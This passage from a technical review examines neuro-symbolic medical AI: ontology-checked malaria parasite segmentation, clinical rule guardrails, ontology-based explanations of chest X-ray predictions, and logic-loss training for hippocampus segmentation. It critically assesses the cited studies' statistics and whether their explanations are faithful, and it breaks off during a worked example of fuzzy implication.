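The retinal systems applied their rules to the network's detections without checking whether those detections were correct. A program can also check a network's outputs against an ontology and discard, change or flag any that contradict it. Whether this helps depends on how often the outputs that contradict the ontology are wrong, and on what happens to those that are correct.

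### How SegNet labels a blood film

Malaria parasites (genus *Plasmodium*) spend part of their lives inside red blood cells. A microscopist looks for them in a stained blood smear and tries to identify the species and life stage: ring, trophozoite (the growing form), schizont (the dividing form) or gametocyte (the sexual form). This takes about 15 minutes per sample, according to Loddo, Fadda and Di Ruberto (2022) in *An Empirical Evaluation of Convolutional Networks for Malaria Diagnosis*.

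A group at the American University of Nigeria automates the task with SegNet, a segmentation network that Badrinarayanan, Kendall and Cipolla (2015) designed mainly for road scenes. Its first half, the encoder, has 13 layers of learned filters. Pooling steps between them shrink the image by keeping only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block. Pooling blurs edges, which is a problem for something as small as a parasite, so SegNet also stores the position of the largest value in each block. The second half, the decoder, enlarges the result by putting each value back in its stored position and using further filters to fill the gaps.

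The final layer computes label probabilities for each pixel independently. Nothing in it requires the pixels of one cell to have the same label, so the network may label half a parasite as *P. falciparum*, the species most likely to cause severe malaria, and the other half as *P. vivax*.

### From pixels to "hasCleft AND hasDots"

Jillahi, Ayem and Samuel (2024), in *A Semantic Ontology-Driven Explainable Classifier for Identifying Plasmodium Species and Stages*, turn SegNet's mask into a statement in three steps:

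1. SegNet labels pixels with features named in an ontology of pathogens.
2. If a label occurs in the mask, a program records that feature as present.
3. A reasoning module looks for a class whose definition fits the recorded features, and prints the class together with those features.

For one infected sample, the printed result is "Parasitized: hasCleft AND hasDots". The cleft is a Maurer's cleft and the dots are Schüffner's dots, two kinds of speck that staining can reveal in an infected red blood cell.

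A clinician can check this statement, and it doesn't hold up well. The table in MSD Manuals' *Diagnostic Features of Plasmodium Species in Blood Smears* shows that, of these two species, only *P. falciparum* has Maurer's clefts and only *P. vivax* has Schüffner's dots. Jillahi and colleagues nevertheless interpret the pair as a sign of *P. falciparum*. *Malaria*, a reference page of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, describes the clefts as similar to the dots but larger and coarser, and notes that their visibility depends on the smear and the stain. SegNet may therefore have given both labels to the same kind of speck.

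A suitable ontology would have caught this. In simplified notation:

```
cell_1   hasFeature   MaurersCleft
cell_1   hasFeature   SchueffnersDots

a cell with MaurersCleft      contains   P. falciparum
a cell with SchueffnersDots   contains   P. vivax or P. ovale
a cell contains parasites of only one species
```

A reasoner derives a contradiction from these lines. The last line must apply only to single cells, because patients sometimes carry two species at once. If it applied to a whole blood film, it would rule out a correct diagnosis of mixed infection.

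Step 2 also makes false features likely. In a 256 × 256 pixel image, a false-alarm rate of one pixel in 100,000 gives a 48% chance of at least one false pixel, if the errors are independent. Requiring a minimum number of connected pixels would remove most of these false features.

Another printed result reads "Non-parasitized: hasNo (Egg) AND hasNo (Parasite)". The egg condition is true of every patient, since malaria parasites have no egg stage in human blood. The paper gives three such examples and no accuracy figures.

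### Filtering training data with the ontology

In a later study, the ontology checks the examples a network learns from. Jillahi, Usman and Nche (2026), in *Semantic Explanation for Malaria Diagnosis*, wanted to reduce the work of annotation, which took their pathologists about 35 minutes per image. At that rate, annotating all 6,000 of their images by hand would take about 3,500 hours. Three pathologists instead annotated 500, about 290 hours of work, and a SegNet trained on these annotated the rest. Pellet then compared the machine annotations with NCBITaxon, a standard taxonomy of organisms to which the team had added expected features of the parasites, and discarded the 5.7% that contradicted the ontology.

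The team then trained identical networks on expert annotations, on filtered machine annotations and on unfiltered ones:

| Measure | Expert | Machine, filtered | Machine, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Intersection over union | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Pixel accuracy | 92.7% | 90.5% | 82.1% |
| Semantic grounding | 94.2% | 92.6% | 78.4% |
| Clinicians' trust, out of 5 | 4.7 | 4.4 | 3.6 |

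Intersection over union is the area that two regions share, divided by the area they cover together. The difference between expert and filtered annotations was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), and both did significantly better than unfiltered ones. But a non-significant difference doesn't show that two methods are equally good. That would require choosing an acceptable drop in performance in advance and showing that the real drop is smaller.

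Semantic grounding is the share of predictions that agree with the ontology, as checked by Pellet and a set of database queries. It therefore doesn't measure accuracy. The same ontology also filtered the training data, so a mistaken rule would raise the score of the model trained on that data instead of lowering it.

### Did the ontology cause the gain?

The improvement in Dice from 0.71 to 0.83 is surprisingly large, because the two machine-annotated training sets should differ only in the 5.7% of annotations that Pellet removed. If the unfiltered annotations had an average Dice of 0.71 and every discarded one was completely wrong, with a Dice of 0, the rest would average only 0.71 / 0.943, or 0.75. This comparison is rough, since the published scores belong to networks trained on the annotations, and bad examples can do disproportionate damage. Still, something else may have contributed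 to the improvement.

It is also unclear which annotations Pellet removed. Jillahi and colleagues describe them as conflicts between species and life stage. According to CDC, all four stages occur in the blood in every species the study covers, although *P. falciparum* schizonts are seldom seen there. No pairing of species and stage is therefore impossible. Several CDC photographs show the paper's example of an implausible pairing, *P. vivax* at the ring stage.

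The sample supposedly contained no rings, so a rule against them may never have fired. Pellet may have mostly removed regions where SegNet had assigned pixels to different species or stages. A majority vote among each cell's pixels would resolve such conflicts without an ontology. The study needed to compare Pellet with that vote, and with dropping the 5.7% of annotations SegNet was least sure of. If either method had worked as well as Pellet, the medical knowledge would have added nothing.

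The sample is also in doubt. Jillahi and colleagues say they selected their 6,000 images, balanced across four species and three stages, from 27,558 in the public database MP-IDB. But Loddo and colleagues, two of whom helped create MP-IDB, count 229 images in it. The number 27,558 matches the size of a different collection, from the US National Institutes of Health, which has only healthy cells and cells with *P. falciparum* rings.

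An MP-IDB image can show many cells, but cropping them out doesn't provide enough examples of every stage. When Loddo and colleagues cut the *P. falciparum* images into single parasites, they got 1,230 rings but only seven gametocytes, and a balanced set of 6,000 would need about 500 gametocytes. Rotated and shifted copies could make up the number, but copies of one parasite might then end up in both the training and the test data and inflate every score. Loddo and colleagues split their data before copying to prevent this. The 2026 study does not report whether it split its data before or after copying.

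The paper also describes expert masks for only 500 images. A test set of one tenth of the 6,000 images would contain 600, so either some reference masks came from elsewhere or the test set was smaller.

### Features the network never saw

The 2026 system also words its explanations differently. SegNet now predicts only species and stage, and Pellet adds the features that the ontology associates with them. For a cell labelled as a *P. falciparum* schizont, the output includes `hasExpectedFeature.Maurer'sCleft`. Jillahi and colleagues state that this does not mean the network detected a cleft. This is more accurate than the 2024 wording, but it makes the explanation useless for catching errors. If SegNet mistakes *P. vivax* for *P. falciparum*, the explanation will still mention Maurer's clefts. Even when the label is correct, the cell may have no clefts, since the CDC describes them as rare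 in *P. falciparum* schizonts.

The trust scores came from three parasitologists, who did not know which version they were rating. They found that the ontology's statements added transparency. The study did not test whether they trusted correct outputs more than incorrect ones, so the scores are not evidence that their trust was appropriate. The study also labels the agreement between the three raters (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.77 for the filtered version) "interpretability", but raters can agree about an explanation without understanding it.

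### Guardrails for clinical decisions

*From engineering principles to healthcare practice* (Domingues, 2026) applies the same kind of check to clinical decisions. An OWL 2 ontology defines the medical concepts, and SWRL rules act as "clinical guardrails" that enforce guidelines and safety limits. A guardrail might, for instance, stop the system from recommending a drug to a patient with a recorded allergy to it. A selection policy chooses a data-driven or probabilistic method for each decision problem, and templates turn the reasoning into a written explanation.

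Domingues evaluated a prototype on a cancer task using SEER, a US cancer registry, and an intensive-care task using MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records. Neither task used images. A guardrail could check facts derived from an image in the same way, but these results don't show how it would handle the errors image networks make.

With the rules, the rate of contraindicated recommendations (ones that a patient's condition rules out) fell from 18% to 6%. The area under the ROC curve was 0.84 for cancer and 0.87 for intensive care. Domingues calls the improvement a 78% reduction in guideline violations, although a fall from 18% to 6% is a 67% reduction. The larger figure may include other kinds of violation.

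The abstract does not report how often the rules fired or the area under the curve for the same models without rules, so it doesn't support the claim that accuracy was maintained. The area under the curve may also be the wrong measure, because it depends only on how the model ranks patients, and blocking a drug at the end leaves that ranking unchanged even if the drug was the right one.

A rule that always blocks should prevent every violation it covers, so the remaining 6% needs explaining. Either the rules did not cover some contraindications, the records lacked the necessary facts, or some rules only warned. Gaps in the rules would call for more rules, and gaps in the records for better records, but rules that only warn may be working as intended.

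### When a rule is wrong

Suppose a designer really did write the rule that *P. vivax* has no ring stage, and the network correctly labels a cell as a *P. vivax* ring. The consequences depend on what the system does when an output breaks a rule:

| Action | Effect on the correct label | Who could notice the bad rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | The cell has no label, or disappears from the training data | Somebody who inspects the discarded labels |
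| Replace | The cell gets a permitted but wrong label, such as *P. falciparum* ring | Nobody, unless the system keeps the original |
| Warn | The label stays, with a false warning | The microscopist who reads the warning |
| Ask for review | The label waits for a person to confirm it | The reviewer |

Rejecting *P. vivax* rings before training does lasting damage, because the next network has no examples of them to learn from and will probably misclassify such cells. Replacing the label with "*P. falciparum*" can directly harm a patient, because *P. vivax* can lie dormant in the liver and cause a relapse months or years later, which a doctor reading the wrong label would have no reason to expect. Warnings and reviews are safer, but they take time, and people who see many false warnings may stop reading them.

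A little algebra shows how good a rule must be before replacement pays off. Let $q$ be the share of flagged outputs that are really wrong, and $r$ the chance that the replacement is right when the original was wrong. Before the change, a share $1-q$ of the flagged outputs is correct. Afterwards the share is $qr$, since every output that was right has become wrong. Replacement improves accuracy only if

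$$qr > 1 - q, \quad\text{that is,}\quad q > \frac{1}{1+r}$$

If replacements are right half the time, replacing the flagged outputs makes the diagnoses worse unless at least two thirds of those outputs were wrong. If only 60% were wrong, the diagnoses would get worse even though every output would now satisfy the rule.

Neither the malaria study nor Domingues's abstract reports $q$. Measuring it for the malaria filter would have taken little work. Assuming one annotation per image, 5.7% of the 5,500 machine-annotated images is about 310, and a pathologist could have reviewed a sample of them.

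### When a rule is out of date

Rules can also become outdated. Geneticists have split the malaria parasite *P. ovale* into two species, so an ontology that has only the old name could reject a network's correct use of a new one. Outdated rules can also miss an unsafe recommendation, which is harder to notice. If a new guideline adds a contraindication and nobody updates the rules, no rule fires and the recommendation appears to have passed a safety check.

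This seems to be common. *Neuro-symbolic LLM Integration in Clinical Medicine* (Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies of medical systems that join a language model to rules, ontologies or other structured knowledge. Eight studies reported outdated knowledge, the most frequent failure. Seven reported the next most frequent, a failure to match ordinary words to medical terms, as when one system did not recognise "liver gunk".

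Domingues, in *A hybrid decision support system using rule-based and AI methods*, describes a separate system for prostate cancer that uses rules without machine learning. It encodes 23 guidelines as 1,236 rules. Each rule names its source guideline and version, so when a guideline changes, maintainers can find the rules that depend on it. If rules conflict, the program takes the guidelines' dates into account. Gárate, Chausa and colleagues (2026), in *A Governance and Evaluation Framework for Deterministic, Rule-Based Clinical Decision Support*, take a similar approach to antibiotics. Their rules can be updated separately from the rest of the system, and the system gives no recommendation when the conditions for one are not met.

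Up-to-date guidelines don't help if the facts fed into the rules are poor. The prostate system placed all ten test patients in the right risk group, but its treatment suggestions passed in only four of ten cases, according to the results section (the abstract gives a concordance of 0.80). Domingues mainly blames incomplete case reports and a crude estimate of life expectancy, which relies heavily on a broad category of general health. It gave one 59-year-old 5.2 years to live and one 77-year-old 8.9, and the treatment rules used both numbers unchecked.

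### Does more authority for the rules bring better results?

Gorenshtein and colleagues sort the systems in their review by how much power the symbolic part has over the language model. For each design they give the median improvement over the baselines that the studies had chosen:

| Design | What the symbolic part does | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Structured output | Processes the model's answer without checking it | 9% |
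| Rule-guided generation | Adds rules or standard terms to the model's input | 16% |
| Knowledge retrieval | Finds relevant facts for the model to use | 26% |
| Iterative validation | Rejects bad answers and asks for new ones | 40% |

In iterative validation, a program checks the answer against the rules and returns any errors to the model, which tries again. If no attempt passes within a fixed number of rounds, the system abstains. Gorenshtein and colleagues conclude that veto power brings the largest gains. They may be right, but these medians can't establish it, because the four groups differ in much more than authority.

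First, the tasks differ. The systems with a veto include one that diagnoses sleep disorders, one that answers exam questions and one that extracts facts from written scan reports. *Neuro-symbolic AI for auditable cognitive information extraction from medical reports* describes such an extraction system, which connects GPT-4 to a rule-based expert system. Tasks like this have definite answers that a program can check. Designers may choose a veto where good rules already exist, and any use of rules may do well on those tasks.

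The gains are also relative to different baselines. The sleep system raised accuracy from 82.6% to 99.5%, a relative gain of 20% that removed almost all errors. Another system with a veto rose from 55.0% to 88.3%, a relative gain of 61%, but still made far more errors than the sleep system. A group with weaker baselines can therefore show a larger median gain without having better rules.

The groups are also small. Only 14 of the 21 studies made a numerical comparison, and the 40% median appears to come from four of them, with gains of about 5%, 20%, 59% and 61%. It falls in the wide gap between the middle two. The review also lists a liver-disease system with a gain of 15% among those that verify answers in cycles. Counting it with the other four would lower the median to 20%, below that of knowledge retrieval. The largest gain came from a system that sorts patients' messages by urgency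 and has no veto. The review's text gives this gain as 126%, but the scores in its table imply 226%.

The quality of the evidence is also uncertain. The review's text rates all 21 studies as having a high risk of bias, but its table gives that rating to only six.

A fairer test would use one model, one task and one set of rules, and vary only what happens when an answer breaks a rule. It would count both the errors the rules caught and the correct answers they blocked, and report the time, cost and expert work involved. The validation systems in the review took between 2 and 88 seconds per query, one study reported a hundredfold increase in cost, and experts spent 18 months writing the rules for another.

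## Explaining chest X-ray predictions with an ontology

Other systems use the ontology only to explain a prediction that the network has already made. A group at King Abdulaziz University in Jeddah published two chest X-ray systems of this kind in January 2026. *Anatomy-Guided Hybrid CNN–ViT Model with Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Early Diagnosis* (Almughamisi, Abosamra and colleagues, 2026) pairs the convolutional network EfficientNetV2 with a vision transformer. *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness* (Almughamisi, Abosamra and colleagues, 2026), published twelve days later, uses a newer convolutional network, ConvNeXtV2, and different rules.

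A convolutional network builds its representation of an image from small filters, so it captures local texture well. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and compares each patch with all the others, which helps with findings that depend on proportion, such as an enlarged heart. The classifier receives numbers from both and returns a separate probability for each finding, since one patient can have several.

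### From heat map to sentence

The explanation starts with Grad-CAM, a method for drawing heat maps. The last convolutional layer produces a set of grids $A^k$, each of which records where one learned filter responds. For a finding $c$ with score $y^c$, Grad-CAM calculates how strongly the score reacts to changes in each grid, averages this over the grid's $Z$ cells, and uses the averages as weights:

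$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

The ReLU function replaces negative values with zero, leaving only the areas that support the finding. In the EfficientNet system, the grid has 12 × 12 cells, each covering a square of 32 × 32 pixels after the program enlarges the map to the size of the X-ray.

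The program then compares the heat map with outlines of the lungs and heart from CheXmask, a public collection of anatomical masks for chest X-rays. The EfficientNet system deletes all heat outside the masks and averages the rest within particular regions, such as the costophrenic angle, the corner between the diaphragm and the ribs where fluid tends to collect. The ConvNeXt system also measures how much of the heat falls outside the masks. Its rules use the shares of heat in the lungs, over the heart, near the top or bottom of the lungs, and along their edge.

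Next, a fuzzy membership function turns each measurement into a degree of truth between 0 and 1. The EfficientNet system uses an S-shaped curve:

$$\mu(p_c) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\text{Conf}_c - \tau_c)}}$$

Here $\text{Conf}_c$ is the measurement, $\tau_c$ is the level at which the degree of truth reaches 0.5, and $\beta$ sets how steeply it rises. Suppose the average heat at the base of the lung is 0.60, with $\tau_c = 0.40$ and $\beta = 10$. The degree of truth is then $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 0.88. The same heat map would give 0.73 with $\beta = 5$ and 0.98 with $\beta = 20$. These numbers are invented because the paper gives no values for $\beta$ or $\tau_c$. Without those values, readers can't tell how much heat a score of 0.95 represents.

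Rules combine the degrees of truth. In the EfficientNet system, one rule is that high activation at the costophrenic angle together with low lung density indicates a pleural effusion (fluid between the lung and the chest wall). The system then uses a template to write an explanation, for example that high activity at the base of the right lung, "with blunting of the costophrenic angle", is compatible with an effusion.

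The ConvNeXt system uses straight ramps instead of the S-curve and multiplies degrees of truth to represent "and". Its effusion rule checks for heat that is low in the chest, close to the pleura (the lining of the lung) and inside the lungs, and for a high enough probability from the classifier. The strongest rule for each finding sets that finding's "ontology support score".

### Whether the ontology can change a prediction

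Almughamisi and colleagues describe the ontology layer in their ConvNeXt system as a post hoc component on top of a finished network, so it can't affect what the network learns. They also designed a training penalty for attention outside the chest, but switched it off because they lacked masks for some images.

The EfficientNet paper is less clear. It calls the ontology module a post hoc explainer, and its formula for the final probabilities contains nothing from the ontology. Yet Almughamisi and colleagues also write that the system confines attention to relevant anatomy "before making decisions", and that this reduced false positives. Their ablation study seems to support that claim at first sight:

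| Version | Mean area under the ROC curve | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network + transformer | 0.882 | 89.8% |
| The same, with a loss that favours rare findings | 0.892 | 90.6% |
| The same, with CheXmask in training instead | 0.901 | 91.4% |
| Full system, with heat-map masking and ontology | 0.906 | 93.9% |

The last row adds 2.5 points of accuracy, but a module that runs after the prediction can't have produced them. They more likely come from the loss that favours rare findings, which the full system uses but the CheXmask row does not list. CheXmask may well have helped too, since its outlines also train the network to segment the lungs and heart. Any gain from that training would be evidence for anatomical supervision and would remain if every rule were removed. Almughamisi and colleagues say of the ontology layer that "AUROC barely moves" and call this intentional.

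The ontology affects the content of the report. The EfficientNet system ranks its diagnostic statements with a softmax, which makes the scores add up to 1. The paper's classifier does not use softmax, because one patient can have several findings. If a patient had only two candidate findings, equally well supported, the ranking would give each 50%, however strong the evidence.

So both ontologies explain the output without constraining it, and the accuracy figures are evidence about the classifiers only.

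### How good the classifiers are

The EfficientNet system was trained on ChestX-ray14, a collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) whose labels come from written reports. Its mean area under the ROC curve was 0.906 across 14 findings on that collection and 0.85 across seven findings on CheXpert, a collection from Stanford. The ConvNeXt system reached 0.953 on 3,010 test images from VinBigData, a set of 15,000 X-rays on which radiologists had marked abnormalities with boxes. Almughamisi and colleagues also report 0.911 on the NIH images and 0.849 on CheXpert as external tests, but for the NIH test they used a version trained on 78,629 other images from the same collection. The CheXpert result must also come from that version, because it includes oedema and pneumonia, which VinBigData has no labels for. The paper therefore contains no evidence on how the network trained on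 VinBigData performs on other collections.

The two papers also report the same area under the curve, to four decimal places, for eight of the 14 NIH findings, and all seven of their CheXpert results agree after rounding. Two separately trained networks with different designs would almost never produce such closely matching results.

Some scores also contradict each other. For the VinBigData category "other lesion", the published precision and F1 score imply that the ConvNeXt system found 219 of 227 cases, with 54 false alarms among 2,783 images without such a lesion. The ROC curve must pass through that point and can never fall, so the area under it is at least

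$$\frac{219}{227} \times \left(1 - \frac{54}{2783}\right) \approx 0.946$$

The paper reports 0.908. The same calculation for pneumonia in the EfficientNet paper gives at least 0.97, while that paper reports 0.86. These classifiers may still work well, but their published scores can't all be right.

### Who judged the explanations

Almughamisi and colleagues write that board-certified radiologists reviewed the EfficientNet system's explanations and found, "with 96% consensus", that the reasoning matched normal diagnostic practice. They don't say how many radiologists took part, how many cases they saw or what they had to decide. Even a well-documented version of this study would measure only how plausible the explanations are, because radiologists can't tell from a sensible explanation whether the network reached its diagnosis that way.

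The paper also reports that on average 95% of the heat lay inside the lung and heart masks. The system deletes the heat outside those masks, so this figure means little unless it was measured before the deletion, which the paper doesn't specify. The paper interprets the 97% figure for pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) as heat within the pleural space, although the masks outline whole organs.

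No one evaluated the ConvNeXt system's sentences, but the study compared its heat maps with the radiologists' boxes. It measured how much the hottest fifth of each image overlapped the boxes for the corresponding finding. The mean intersection over union was 0.43. The region touched a box in 99.9% of cases, but Almughamisi and colleagues acknowledge that this is easy for such a large region.

Even the 0.43 is hard to explain for small findings. The intersection over union of a heated region and a smaller box can't exceed the box's area divided by the region's area. If the region covers a fifth of the image, the value reported for nodules and masses, also 0.43, requires boxes that cover more than 8% of the image on average. On a 35 × 43 cm film, that is a square about 11 cm wide, whereas a nodule is by definition no more than 3 cm across. Large masses and images with several boxes would raise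 the average, but probably not to 8%.

### The faithfulness objection

Grad-CAM shows where a network responded in favour of a finding, but not what the network recognised there. The rules instead supply what a radiologist would normally look for.

A chest drain could lead the EfficientNet system to give a false reason even when its diagnosis and location are correct. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax by inserting a drain, so many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" contain one. Almughamisi and colleagues cite an earlier study of the NIH images in which heat maps showed that networks relied on these drains. A drain can run towards the top of the lung, inside the mask. A network that had learned to recognise drains would produce heat there, and the system's rule would attribute the diagnosis to activity at the top of the pleura and missing blood vessels. The same network could then miss an untreated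 pneumothorax, when a warning matters most.

The EfficientNet paper describes no step that measures lung density, missing vessels or the blunting of an angle, although these are among the reasons given for its predictions. The density condition also looks backwards, since fluid is denser than air-filled lung. The score for an enlarged heart is based on a measurement, the area of the heart divided by that of the chest, but this is calculated from the masks and would be the same if the classifier had ignored the heart's size. The ratio could be a useful check on the diagnosis, but it doesn't explain how the classifier reached it.

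The heat maps also leave out the transformer. Both systems compute them from the convolutional branch, although the transformer supplies 768 of the 1,280 numbers that reach the classifier in the EfficientNet system and 768 of 1,792 in the ConvNeXt system. If the transformer detected an effusion, the explanation would still be based on the convolutional network's response.

Agreement between the ontology and the classifier is also weak evidence of faithfulness. In the ConvNeXt system, the classifier's probability is an input to the rules, so a confident prediction tends to raise its own support score. In one example, the system gave an enlarged aorta a probability of 0.995 and a support score of 0.95, but the rule that fired was a generic lung rule, although the ontology places this finding at the aorta.

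### Tests that could settle it

Researchers could test these explanations directly by changing the network or the image.

- **Randomised weights.** Replace the network's learned weights with random numbers and generate the explanations again. Sentences that barely change can't depend on what the network learned. The EfficientNet system's heart ratio would not change at all if the masks stayed the same.
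- **Removed regions.** Cover the area that the sentence mentions and measure how far the probability falls. The network may also react to the patch itself, so the test needs realistic filling and a comparison with patches of the same size elsewhere.
- **Altered findings.** Edit the effusion out of an X-ray but leave everything else, including any drain. If the probability stays high, the fluid was not the reason. Adding a drain to a healthy chest would test the opposite case.

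Neither X-ray paper reports any of these. *Aligning Multimodal Patient Evidence with Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Clinical LLMs* (2026) tests the effect of removing inputs in a different setting, a language model that ranks possible conditions using patient records and PrimeKG, a graph of linked biomedical facts. The model's score fell from 0.575 to 0.427 without laboratory results but did not change significantly without imaging (0.590), so an explanation based on the scan would have been doubtful. In a separate check, 79.5% of the links that the model cited exist in PrimeKG, but only 16.5% of its outputs reproduced the exact path to the answer. Deleting the correct link cut accuracy to 0.7%, so the model evidently needed that link even though its explanations seldom traced the path correctly.

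*Symbols and Neurons*, a July 2026 review of 273 studies by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, recommends that papers report faithfulness and rule satisfaction alongside accuracy. It also calls for precise descriptions of the symbolic assumptions, user studies or audits where the stakes are high, and benchmarks that come with machine-readable knowledge. The review found few studies with human participants. By these standards, the ConvNeXt paper does well to state that its anatomical penalty was turned off, but the EfficientNet paper falls short because it omits the parameters of its membership function.

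### What an unfaithful explanation can still reveal

A defender of these systems could reply that an explanation can be a useful warning even if it isn't faithful. If most of the heat lies outside the chest, something is probably wrong, whatever the network recognised there. The ConvNeXt system can give this warning because it measures the heat before masking it, but the EfficientNet system can't, because it removes the heat outside the chest before its rules run.

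In the ConvNeXt system's own effusion example, a radiologist would learn more from the heat percentage than from the explanatory sentence, which hides a warning sign. Only 43.9% of the heat lay inside the lungs and heart. Almughamisi and colleagues attribute the rest to spill-over around the diaphragm, which is plausible for fluid at the base of the lung. Yet the effusion rule fired with a strength of about 0.95. A product of numbers between 0 and 1 can't exceed its smallest factor, so either the system treated 43.9% as at least 0.95 true for the condition "inside the lungs", or the rule that fired ignored this condition.

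The support score sometimes differs from the probability. For lung opacity in the same patient, the classifier gave 0.94 and the ontology only about 0.60. The test images could show whether such gaps are informative, by checking whether predictions with low support are wrong more often than others with similar probabilities. The paper does not report this check. A low support score also can't warn doctors about a missed finding, because the system explains only the findings it predicts. Radiologists had marked pleural thickening on this X-ray too, but the network missed it, so the explanations didn't mention it. Researchers have studied separately, with dermatologists, whether doctors act on such warnings.

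### Recording the inference instead

The faithfulness problem largely disappears if a program reasons by applying rules and records each step. In *Proof-Grounded Patient-Specific Clinical Explanations from Knowledge-Graph Reasoning*, Das, Sil and Sarkar (2026) built such an explanation engine for dengue, malaria and influenza. It uses tables of symptoms and test results, not images. An earlier program by Das scores each disease by comparing the patient's values with a knowledge graph. According to *Training-Free Clinical Reasoning through Medical Ontologies and Cognitive Mapping* (2026), that program's trace shows the quantities used to compute the score, so no second model has to reconstruct them. The new engine applies explicit rules to the earlier program's results and records the premises, conclusion and reason for each step.

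For one patient, the trace lists concentrated blood and a slightly low platelet count as evidence for dengue. The patient's white-cell data do not match the dengue pattern, so the engine records them as observed but inactive rather than missing. The records contain no result for NS1, a dengue virus protein. The engine may recommend a test to fill such a gap only if a fixed policy lists that test.

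The fields for logical facts and for the report were filled in all 33,867 traces, three for each of 11,289 patients, but this doesn't show that the entries were correct. The exported data were 99.29% consistent about which evidence was available.

A smaller experiment by Das and colleagues is more informative because it resembles the altered-findings test. They took 90 traces and relabelled some observed evidence as missing. This changed the recommendations in 20 traces, and ten calls for urgent review disappeared. Replaying the rules reproduced all 40 individual changes, so the rules determined the recommendations.

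Das and colleagues call the traces "partial execution records", partly because some steps keep no more than eight features. The earlier program also makes its final diagnosis by sorting patients into two clusters, so a dengue diagnosis can depend on the other patients in the dataset. One patient's trace can't fully show that dependence.

Das and colleagues claim that their system is auditable but say they have not established that it is clinically correct. Their two clinicians reviewed only the recommendation policy. The team has not extended the engine to images, which would require a recorded link from each image to the findings that the rules use. A network would have to supply those findings, and it might still mistake a drain for a pneumothorax.

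## Anatomical rules in the training of a segmentation network

The malaria and chest X-ray systems used their ontologies to filter training examples or explain finished predictions. Rules can also be part of training, through a logic loss that grows when the network's outputs break the rules. *Integrating Background Knowledge in Medical Semantic Segmentation with Logic Tensor Networks* (Bergamin, Dimitri and Aiolli, 2025) tests this approach on segmenting the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that is important for memory. Doctors use its volume to help diagnose and monitor Alzheimer's disease.

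The network divides each MRI scan into background, the anterior hippocampus (the head) and the posterior hippocampus (the body and tail). It is a SwinUNETR, in which a transformer compares image patches within small windows and a decoder builds a full-size mask. Without rules, the network sometimes draws a thin border of one part around the other. No real hippocampus looks like this, but the error barely affects the Dice score because the border contains few voxels.

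### Four rules about two regions

Bergamin and colleagues start from four rules:

- The anterior part is connected to the posterior part.
- The anterior part does not contain the posterior part.
- The posterior part does not contain the anterior part.
- The two parts have similar volumes.

All four concern the relation between two regions, and none restricts the shape of a single region. In logic, the two rules about containment become one formula. Agreement with the expert's mask also becomes a formula, so the network has four to satisfy:

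| In words | In logic |
|---|---|
| Every predicted mask overlaps the expert's mask | $\forall x, y:\ \text{Dice}(x, y)$ |
| In every predicted mask, the parts are connected | $\forall \hat{y}:\ \text{Connected}(\hat{y})$ |
| In no predicted mask does one part contain the other | $\forall \hat{y}:\ \neg\,\text{Nested}(\hat{y})$ |
| In every predicted mask, the parts have similar volumes | $\forall \hat{y}:\ \text{SimVol}(\hat{y})$ |

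The logic is very simple, with one predicate per formula. The anatomical knowledge is in the code that computes the predicates, and that code doesn't always compute what the predicates' names describe.

"Connected" uses the Chamfer distance $d$, which is the average distance from each voxel in one part to the closest voxel in the other part, plus the same average in the other direction. The score for how connected the parts are is $e^{-0.001\,d^2}$. It measures how close the parts are on average, not whether they touch. For example, if two rows of five voxels are placed end to end, the distances from one row's voxels to the other row are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The average is 3 each way, so $d = 6$ and the score is 0.965. Two rows of three voxels placed end to end with an empty voxel between them have distances of 2, 3 and 4. These have the same average, so the score is also 0.965, although the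 rows are disconnected.

To check for "nested" parts, the program picks random pairs of voxels in one part and tests points along the straight line between them. If any point lies in the other part, the program reports nesting. This catches the thin border, because a line across the ring passes through what the ring encloses. But it can also flag a correct mask, since a line between two ends of a curved region may cross its neighbour.

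"SimVol" allows a difference of 5,000 voxels before the score drops below 1. A whole human hippocampus is roughly 3 to 4 cubic centimetres, or 3,000 to 4,000 voxels at the study's stated resolution of one cubic millimetre. A mask could therefore omit one part and still satisfy this rule.

### Logic with degrees of truth

Training adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, so the loss must change when a weight changes slightly. A rule that can only be true or false keeps the same value until it switches from one to the other. Logic Tensor Networks (LTNs) instead use degrees of truth between 0 and 1 (Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, *Logic Tensor Networks*, 2020). A predicate can be any function with outputs in that range, including the probability a neural network assigns to a class.

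Arithmetic then replaces the logical connectives:

| Logic | Degree of truth |
|---|---|
| not $a$ | $1 - a$ |
| $a$ and $b$ | $ab$ |
| $a$ or $b$ | $a + b - ab$ |
| if $a$ then $b$ | $1 - a + ab$ |

If $a$ and $b$ are exactly 0 or 1, these formulas give the same answers as ordinary logic, and between those values their results change smoothly. The fuzzy logic in the retinal example used the maximum degree for "or". LTNs can use that too, but the maximum passes a training signal to only one of its inputs.

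"For all" needs a function that combines many degrees into one. The strict choice is the lowest degree, which again sends a signal to one example only. Badreddine and colleagues recommend a smooth version of the minimum:

$$\forall:\quad 1 - \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-a_i)^p\right)^{1/p}$$

Suppose a rule is 0.9 true for each of three scans and 0.2 true for a fourth. With $p = 1$ the formula gives the average, 0.73. With $p = 2$ it gives 0.59, and with $p = 10$ it gives 0.30. As $p$ grows, the result approaches the lowest value, 0.2. A high $p$ makes training concentrate on the worst scans, which helps if the network is wrong about them but does harm if they are genuine exceptions to the rule.

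### Two ways to satisfy an implication

None of the four hippocampus formulas contains an "if", but most clinical rules do. Consider the rule that if a region is the posterior hippocampus, it touches the anterior hippocampus. Let $a = 0.9$ be the degree to which the network labels the region as posterior, and $b = 0.2$ the degree to which it touches the anterior part. The rule's truth is

$$1 - a + ab = 1 - 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.28$$

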